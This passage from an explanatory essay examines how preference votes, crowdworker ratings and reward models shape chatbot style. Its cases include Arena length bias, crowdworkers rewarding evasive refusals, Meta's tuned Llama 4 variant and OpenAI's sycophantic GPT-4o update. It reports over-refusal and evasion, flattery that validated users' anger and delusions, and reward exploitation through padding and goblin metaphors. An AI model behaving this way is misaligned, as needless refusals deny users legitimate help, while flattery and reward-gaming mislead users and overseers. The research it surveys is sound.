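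The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share was 57% when the two answers were close in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. The correlation between a chatbot's typical answer length and its rating was 0.78 before style control and 0.72 after it, so either the adjustment left some length bias in place or the chatbots that wrote more were also better.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with unadjusted ratings |
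|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, scored by an AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers, scored by an AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

The two benchmarks that correlate most strongly with votes are scored by an AI judge, which may like long and well-formatted answers as much as people do, or more. Votes and these benchmarks could therefore agree because of a shared bias. SciCode and GPQA don't use an AI judge, so their correlations with votes are better evidence that votes reflect ability.

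The mathematics results support only limited conclusions. With only ten chatbots, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Only 12% of visitors' questions were about mathematics, and few people need a chatbot for olympiad problems. The chatbot with the best AIME score came eighth with voters, partly because it often used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and then had to rush its answer, which voters reasonably marked down.

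Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days of training. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever". The typical answer from the chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained grew from 61 tokens to 508. The chatbot's style-adjusted rating rose from 207 points behind NVIDIA's own version of the model to 35 behind, but its benchmark results hardly changed. Many visitors probably did want more than 61 tokens, which is only a few sentences, though the added text could also be padding that happened to win votes.

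Another chatbot gained 98 points with answers of about the same length, and the top-rated agent-trained chatbot kept its position after its typical answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305. Across all ten chatbots, changes in rating had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores (correlation −0.19).

One chatbot also gained 68 points with voters while its score for giving harmful help, on a test called StrongREJECT, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Most voters presumably missed this because they had never asked it for anything dangerous. An ad pretest can likewise miss objections to how the ad was made, because viewers see only the ad itself.

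### Voters became harder to please

Unlike the ratings, votes for "both are bad" give some idea of whether the answers were any good. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of models that hadn't changed, such as the dated versions that OpenAI keeps available, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

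Newcomers arrived with higher standards, but that can't fully explain the rise, because it also appears when Chen and colleagues follow the same voters over time. Harder questions don't explain much of it either, since adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the requests reduced the monthly rise only to 1.63 points. The most likely reason is that people had grown used to better chatbots. They may have expected more or become better at spotting faults, but it's impossible to tell which from the votes.

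In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won about two-thirds of the decisive votes, with no trend up or down. This stability supports using the leaderboard to rank models, but makes it a poor measure of whether chatbots are becoming more satisfying. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to beat an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of votes at the end of the period, compared with 19.4% at the start.

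Some complaints that chatbots have become bland may have the same cause. A phrase that seemed fluent in 2023 can seem stale once readers have seen it many times, even if the chatbot uses it no more often than before. Chen and colleagues didn't ask voters why they rejected answers, so this is only a possibility.

### Arena's method in 2026

Style control has been the default view of the leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena also publishes a range of plausible ranks for each model, so readers can see when the votes are too close to rank one chatbot above another.

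According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons since March 2026, and it began counting the votes from them in May. These chats tend to involve longer and harder requests, which should make the votes more informative. The votes also introduced two biases, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company that had answered earlier in the chat, and Arena now corrects for both. Arena counts only the votes that pick a winner in these chats, so the results don't show when voters thought both answers were bad.

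Arena has also begun to measure things that voters can't easily judge. The *Product Changelog* lists a ranking for factual accuracy, added in July 2026, and an index for AI agents, added in October. The index tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. A separate leaderboard for agents records what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. That is closer to recording purchases than to asking viewers whether they liked an ad, though a download doesn't show that the file was good.

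Since July, Arena has also ranked some models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. This makes the original votes more influential, because the reward models can score a chatbot without waiting for new votes. The reward models will probably favor length and formatting, as the voters do, unless Arena corrects for this. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena also shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. Arena can adjust the leaderboard's ratings for style, but a company that trains on the conversations must decide whether to make a similar adjustment in training.

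## Whether raters reward hedging, evasion and vagueness

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. A hedged answer would be "Three or four days, I think, but less if it sat out first." An evasive one would be "I can't give advice on food safety", and a vague one "That depends on many factors, so proper storage is important." A reader might call any of these bland, but only the hedged answer includes an estimate the person can use.

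Arena's voters slightly disfavored answers that express doubt and strongly disfavored evasive ones. Paid raters have sometimes shown the opposite preferences, and reward models' scores often don't match the human preferences they are supposed to predict.

### How crowdworkers came to reward evasion

The clearest case comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described an earlier assistant that the company had trained on the choices of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wrote that this happened because "evasiveness was rewarded as a response to harmful inputs by our crowdworkers".

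This is the closest parallel among chatbots to a pretest that selects inoffensive ads, but the workers may not have liked the evasive replies. Anthropic had asked them to try to get the assistant to say something harmful, and to choose the more harmless of two replies. "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a reply can be, so it would rarely lose. Workers judged helpfulness separately, in other conversations. A footnote gives another possible cause of the evasiveness, which is that Anthropic had asked workers to pick the more *harmful* reply at each step. Such choices could teach a model what to avoid without teaching it how to reply well.

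For the 2022 tests, Anthropic changed the instructions to tell workers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection over the evasive one. Workers had favored evasive replies under the old instructions. When workers followed the new ones, the assistant trained on the old choices got worse harmlessness ratings late in its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that this was because it was becoming more evasive.

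Anthropic also replaced the workers' judgments of harm with those of an AI model that followed a short list of written principles. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive. But with too much training, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. No person had judged those replies for harm during training, so raters who preferred inoffensive text can't have directly caused the phrases. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

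### How people react to refusals

Some developers now train chatbots not to refuse harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes one method, which averages the scores of a reward model and an AI judge. The judge grades each reply from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. Hedging and partial refusals get a 2, so a chatbot trained this way could learn to drop honest doubts as well as needless refusals.

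When current chatbots refuse, they usually give a reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used an AI judge to classify 3,200 replies and found that most models gave ethical reasons that blamed the user.

Users dislike refusals even when they have been told to imagine a bad motive for asking. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful, and assigned each person a motive. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for ways to offend people. Participants liked full answers best, whichever motive they were given.

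Among replies that held something back, participants preferred a partial answer that was "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. This result favors vagueness only over other ways of withholding an answer. Zheng and colleagues also say that partial answers create an illusion of compliance, so some participants may not have noticed that the chatbot was withholding something and, unlike people who get an open refusal, may not have known to look elsewhere.

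With factual questions, the alternative to a refusal may be a wrong answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 replies each. Some replies were correct and others contained deliberate errors. Most participants also saw refusals, in which the AI said it was unable to answer, with or without giving a reason. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong ones, and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. People did not trust a chatbot's other answers more when it sometimes refused. If raters in a preference test respond the same way, the test will favor a chatbot that guesses over one that refuses when it doesn't know.

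Raters also dislike refusals in ordinary writing tasks. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark faults in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another to score overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, including factual errors.

### Whether raters mark down doubt

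Hosking and colleagues then told chatbots to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively, and hid these instructions from the raters. The cautious answers got the lowest quality scores. Across all the answers, how assertive an answer seemed had a correlation of 0.68 with how highly people rated it. This correlation alone doesn't show that raters reward a confident tone, since a better answer may also sound surer.

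The error counts are stronger evidence. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the careful check found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what the experiment was about when they checked the answers, which is a weakness, but factual errors are easier to settle than matters of taste.

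In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same bias in the data that developers use to train reward models. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

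A reward model trained on this data had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with various openings to the answer. Plain openings got an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings gives a predicted chance of more than 99% that people would choose the plain version. That is a far stronger preference than the 9% difference in people's actual choices, although the comparison is rough because people had judged whole texts that also differed in other ways.

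Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues used. They took right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics and general knowledge, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. They argue that a sensible reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong one. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%.

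Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the reward models. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. The corrected models preferred direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

General-purpose chatbots used as judges also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models scored answers to job interview questions, and all seven scored confident answers higher than hedged ones. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, with 3.74 for confident answers and 2.44 for hedged ones. In one pair, the hedged answer said that Big-O notation, which describes how a program's running time grows, is "mainly" about the worst case. The confident answer left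 out "mainly". Programmers also use the notation for average cases, so the hedged answer was arguably more accurate.

Preference training probably does not fill chatbots' factual answers with hedges. Zhou and colleagues found that base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. They found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers. They had told the models to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged hedging, but *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also found that default answers lacked words like "might" and "possibly".

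### Isolating vagueness

A vague answer can be entirely true, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may not notice what it leaves out. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested vagueness along with length, list formatting, jargon and excessive agreement with the user.

To isolate a feature such as vagueness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate it, for example by covering more aspects of the subject in less detail. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the result to reduce the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. One of their vague examples reads "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The specific version explains that regular exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk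 of diabetes.

Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and AI judges. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. The average correlation between a feature's presence and an answer being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, meaning that on average the reward model favored these features and people mildly disliked them.

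When GPT-4o made answers longer without adding information, people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the reward models. The longer answers that win on Arena often do contain more information, so people seem to like the extra content, while reward models seem to favor length itself.

In tests of vagueness, reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time. They disagreed with people in more than half of these cases, so they predicted people's choices no better than chance.

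The human judgments in that comparison come from a narrow sample, though. Most of the questions were about research on language processing, and the three judges were the researchers themselves, because the subject needed expert knowledge. They knew what the study was about, and people in a field may care more about detail than newcomers who want an overview. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is also a list with a heading for each item, while the specific one is ordinary prose. The reward models strongly favored lists, so formatting may explain some of their apparent preference for vague answers.

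The proposed correction is to train reward models on examples in which the vague answer loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the original training data in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. After 1,000 such examples, disagreement with people on vagueness fell by almost 23 percentage points, and the share of vague answers chosen fell by about 30 points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

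The correction worked less well on lists, where the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and on excessive agreement, where it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The training had made the models penalize both features more than people do. Corrections for length can also overshoot. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

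### People's taste or the model's imitation

A reward model can't look up facts or try out advice, so it learns which features usually go with winning answers, and some of those features are only loosely connected with quality. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. When jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the version with more of it about a fifth of the time, but the reward models chose it nearly half the time.

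Hedges may work similarly, because they carry some information. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A rater who has to guess which of two answers is right can reasonably choose the unhedged one. But if a reward model learns to penalize the hedge itself, the chatbot can earn more reward either by getting more answers right or, much more easily, by giving the same wrong answers without hedging.

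*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compared AI and human judges more directly. When correct GPT-4 answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", the share that Llama 3 8B accepted as correct fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. For the larger Llama 3 70B, the share fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges ignored the hedges and went by whether the answer was correct. Hosking and colleagues found that tone did sway crowdworkers, but those crowdworkers had to find errors in whole summaries and guides, while the judges in this study checked mostly short answers. People may rely on tone when answers are hard to check.

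People seem to have a mild bias about hedging, which reward models greatly exaggerate. The evidence suggests that the bias about vagueness comes mainly from the reward models. These models seem to overvalue vague answers to research questions, but Zheng and colleagues found that they undervalue the vague partial answers to risky requests that people prefer to refusals.

### When a hedge wins

On harmful requests, whether raters prefer caution depends on whose interests they have in mind. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred cautious responses when they were looking only for harm, but participants in *Let Them Down Easy!*, who imagined wanting the answer, preferred less cautious ones. Neither group weighed the user's needs against the danger to others, as a chatbot has to.

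On factual questions, hedged answers tend to lose votes, but hedging can still help the user. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game with an AI named Marvin. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up. Before they had any feedback, they relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. When Marvin hedged only on wrong answers, players learned what the hedges meant and made the right choice 97% of the time. When Marvin was sometimes confidently wrong in the early rounds, players made the right choice only 86% of the time in later rounds where its wording matched its accuracy. When it had instead hedged needlessly early on, they reached 98%. Each version had only 25 players, but the results suggest that people forgive too much caution more easily than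 false confidence.

However, a hedge has to be in the right place to help, so rewarding all hedges would be as crude as punishing them all. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces on a board they couldn't see. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. The researchers then added precise descriptions of the pieces to the messages, and hedges to some of the moves they knew were wrong. People then accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the correct ones. But when the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty determined where the hedges went, they could do more harm than good.

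On contested subjects, people seem to favor confident answers less than reward models do. PRISM's raters, who mostly discussed controversial topics, were almost indifferent to whether an answer admitted uncertainty. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) took PRISM questions on subjects such as family and immigration and had GPT-4o write answers that differed in values and style. Reward models and AI judges given no information about the user favored confident, wordy answers. The answers were artificial, and the study didn't ask people which ones they preferred. But if the bias carries over to training, a chatbot could learn to sound confident on questions where reasonable people disagree.

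Readers also differ in how they respond to uncertainty. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment with science news in which admitting uncertainty had no effect on average. Readers who like to hear about uncertainty trusted the scientists more when the story admitted it, but those who don't like to hear about it found a story less credible when an outside scientist raised the uncertainty.

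Expert raters should be better at telling a useful hedge from an empty one, but there is little evidence for this. The "experts" in the study by Hosking and colleagues were the researchers themselves, and the time they spent checking may be what set them apart from the crowdworkers. If so, a company could get much of the benefit by paying ordinary raters to check the facts before they vote.

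## Three cases of models trained or chosen for approval

Most of the preferences that researchers have found among voters and raters are mild. A company that trains a model on mild preferences, or releases whichever of many versions people like best, can still end up with an extreme model. That seems to have happened at Meta and OpenAI in 2025, and the resulting models were gushing and flattering and showed little caution. A third case, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, looks similar but may have had little to do with human approval.

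### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on April 5, 2025. Its announcement cited an Arena rating of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rating belonged to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Willison admitted to missing the mention of the experimental version at first.

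Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Findeis and colleagues gave the same requests to the released version and had Gemini label each pair of answers. In this comparison, a strength of 1 would mean the experimental version showed more of the trait in every pair, and −1 would mean the released version did.

| The experimental version's answer … | Strength |
|---|---|
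| is more verbose | 0.97 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.96 |
| has a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| uses more formal language | −0.37 |
| is more concise | −0.75 |

In 2024, Arena's voters chose the wordier answer 58% of the time. Meta's experimental version was wordier than the released one at least about 97% of the time. The two versions hardly differed in how much they hedged or evaded, so Meta's efforts to please voters didn't involve extra caution.

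The experimental version's style probably helped its ranking considerably. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it fell from second place to fifth when Arena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting. The released version, which Arena added a few days later, came 32nd. That rank makes it look weaker than it was, because many models had nearly the same score, and an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

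Tone seems to account for some of the remaining gap. When Arena also adjusted for emojis and emotional tone, the experimental version dropped in the rankings and Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat them 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask chatbots to insult them for fun.

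These are only correlations, and the mid-2024 votes that Findeis and colleagues analyzed showed almost no preference for enthusiasm. The results may differ because newer models varied more in tone, or because the two teams' labels captured different things. But if the Arena result is right, a chatbot that aims for a neutral tone is at a disadvantage with these voters, the opposite of what we would expect if preference tests made chatbots bland.

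Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it promised to tighten its own rules. AINews quotes a Meta spokesperson who called the model a "chat optimized version" that the company had experimented with. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted when leaving the company that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

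None of these statements explains how Meta gave the model its chatty style. The company could have trained it on people's votes or on example answers in that style, or it could have made many versions and kept the one that voters liked best.

### The best of 27

There is some evidence for the last possibility. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and identified which companies had made the codenamed models. They counted 27 Meta models in the month before Llama 4 came out, plus 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten. Arena let companies test as many variants as it had room for and did not require them to publish scores for those they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

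A company that publishes only its best score gains partly from luck. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each gets 1,000 decisive votes against evenly matched rivals. Each rating would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest of the 27 would be about 22 points too high on average. That rating would imply that the chosen model wins 53% of votes against a model that is actually just as good.

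Singh and colleagues demonstrated this on the real site by secretly entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can hide the lower score can still benefit from the noise by publishing only the higher one.

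Arena has the stronger case about luck. Its better reply is that the benefit doesn't last, because the published model keeps collecting new votes. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as more votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger gain, about 50 points for 20 variants, though their summary gives about 100 points for only ten. Arena pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much difference between variants the researchers chose to assume.

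The other part of the gain is real, and new votes won't remove it. Companies usually finish training with several candidates that are about equally capable but differ in manner. Singh and colleagues entered two such candidates for Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The candidates scored 1097 and 1059, though their margins of error overlap too, so some of the difference may be luck. If voters prefer one candidate's manner, the company that picks it will keep the higher rating. Arena welcomes this, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

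An advertiser who pretests several commercials and airs the top scorer is doing the same thing, usually with fewer candidates, and the number matters. Suppose that a trait such as enthusiasm has a correlation of only 0.3 with the ratings of a company's variants. If the trait and the ratings both follow a bell curve, the winner's expected enthusiasm, measured in standard deviations above the average variant, is

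0.3 × (expected lead of the highest rating).

With two variants, the highest rating is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner is only 0.17 standard deviations more enthusiastic than average. With six, the number of Christmas ideas that Sky tested, the figure is 0.38, and with 27 it is 0.6. A taste for enthusiasm that is too weak to matter in a choice between two versions can therefore matter in a choice among dozens, even if nobody at the company is trying to make the model enthusiastic.

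Singh and colleagues also found that companies can train for the test. As they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the benchmark has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not hold for human voters. This objection is serious because AI judges favor length and formatting at least as much as people do.

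The two sides also disagreed about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues saw no academic laboratory using it and concluded that Arena had offered it only to favored companies. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit of about three variants at a time and publication of every score. Arena agreed only to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, and only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Private testing was common by then. Arena counted more than 300 private tests, compared with about 400 public models.

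### GPT-4o learns to flatter

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By April 28 the company was withdrawing it. The update was sycophantic in that it flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

That was the company's second explanation. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the second, it explained more specifically that it trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main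 reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The changes also involved memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial alone, so it is impossible to say how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

A thumbs-up isn't strictly a preference test, because the user rates one answer without comparing it to another. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) supposes that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that this reward model was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. Lambert understands that people click thumbs-down in frustration, but has long wondered who clicks thumbs-up.

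Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer. ChatGPT and Arena usually work this way. This is an important difference from advertising, because a chatbot can agree with each judge's opinions or praise each judge's business plan, which a commercial can't do for its viewers.

The update's scores on OpenAI's standard sets of test requests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version while others keep the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks didn't include a sycophancy test, so the testers had no score to support their concern. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and later described this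 as "the wrong call".

The OpenAI case reverses the popular version of the "Gorilla" legend, in which people with good judgment went ahead despite a bad test score and had a hit. OpenAI overruled people with good judgment because of a good test score, and had to withdraw the product within days.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a New York Times investigation. The Times reported that a version known inside OpenAI as HH won A/B tests because people returned to ChatGPT more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that HH was sycophantic, but managers approved it to increase engagement. OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, so the two accounts conflict on how much the managers knew. Lambert, writing months before the investigation, thought the sycophancy was simply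 a mistake in training and testing, and said that the people who train models' behavior weren't thinking about retention.

A company can train a model for retention without meaning to. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares releasing updates by A/B test to a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the model changes after a good result and stays as it was after a bad one. A company that keeps only the updates that bring users back does much the same with whole versions of the model. This is slow, since OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but a single update can change the model a great deal.

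OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat bad behavior as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

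These changes gave expert judgment more weight relative to users' approval, but users still wanted warmth. When GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, user forums "erupted" within hours, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. People missed GPT-4o's friendliness, and in October OpenAI brought back a warmer tone.

OpenAI's researchers later found a similar preference in the company's reward models. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write many sets of grading instructions, then looked for those that made an AI judge choose the same answers as a reward model. They did this for two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ChatGPT's users and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies.

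The ordinary users' reward model seemed to favor confident answers that accept the user's premise, and to penalize "over-caution or refusal to guess". It rated concrete results such as code or lists highly even when they contained small errors. The experts' reward model marked down invented details and rated a short refusal above a made-up story. The two groups saw different requests, which could explain some of the contrast, and the instructions for the ordinary users' model matched its choices only about 76% of the time. But the direction of the difference is consistent with what happened to GPT-4o. Training on ordinary users' approval alone would probably make a chatbot too agreeable long before it made it too careful.

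### Where the goblins came from

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The creatures appeared mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, but that many more appeared with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for the cause.

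Most of the mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions were to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained some of this, and a reward used in training explained more. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Training can turn even a small scoring advantage into a strong habit.

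OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers in the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. As the words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also used some of the model's own answers as examples for later training, so a model that liked goblins could teach its successor to like them too. The examples for GPT-5.5 turned out to contain many goblins and gremlins, and the researchers identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. (Most of the frogs were there for good reason.)

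OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training and was released with the habit. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool Codex not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026).

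It isn't clear that any person preferred the goblins. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a reward model trained on people's choices or from an AI judge. An AI judge with a description of the character could easily provide a reward for staying in character. If so, the judge may have treated goblins as a sign of nerdiness. Human approval may have played a smaller part later, because OpenAI warns that a habit can spread when a model's answers end up in preference data. The user reactions OpenAI reports are mostly negative, since its investigation began after people complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar.

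The goblins are good evidence that training can exaggerate a small quirk in a reward, but not a reliable guide to what people like. The stock phrases that Anthropic's assistant picked up from an AI judge in 2022 are a similar case.

### Charming once

If bland means hedged, Maverick and GPT-4o are evidence against the complaint, but GPT-4o is harder to classify if bland means inoffensive. A model that agrees with whatever its user says is unlikely to offend that user, and people who wanted an honest opinion of their work may have found GPT-4o's constant praise as useless as an evasive answer. But encouraging an angry person to act on impulse is risky, and the update offended enough people that OpenAI had to withdraw it.

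All three cases fit the claim about uniformity better. A voter on Arena judges an exclamation mark or a friendly joke in one conversation, where it may be a pleasant surprise, but people who use the chatbot every day get it in every conversation. The experimental Maverick was more enthusiastic than the released version in at least 95% of pairs, whatever people had asked about, so they could learn nothing about their question from its enthusiasm. The goblins bothered OpenAI only once there were many of them.

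The problem is milder when agencies copy one another's dancing ads, because viewers also see commercials from companies that don't. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o affected the default for a service with 500 million weekly users, and the company conceded afterwards that one default could not suit them all. Letting users choose among several personalities might help, but Nerdy was one of those choices, and its mentions of goblins also appeared in replies to people who had never selected it.

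These cases can't show how often approval makes chatbots duller. Like "Gorilla," they became famous because the outcome was strange enough to make a good story. If an update had made ChatGPT slightly more boring, few people would have posted screenshots, and OpenAI would probably never have had to explain what went wrong.

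## How lay and expert readers judge AI poems and stories

Experiments with poems and stories can show whether people simply prefer duller work. A poem has few facts to check, so readers choose mostly by taste, and researchers can compare a chatbot's verse with work that critics have admired for centuries.

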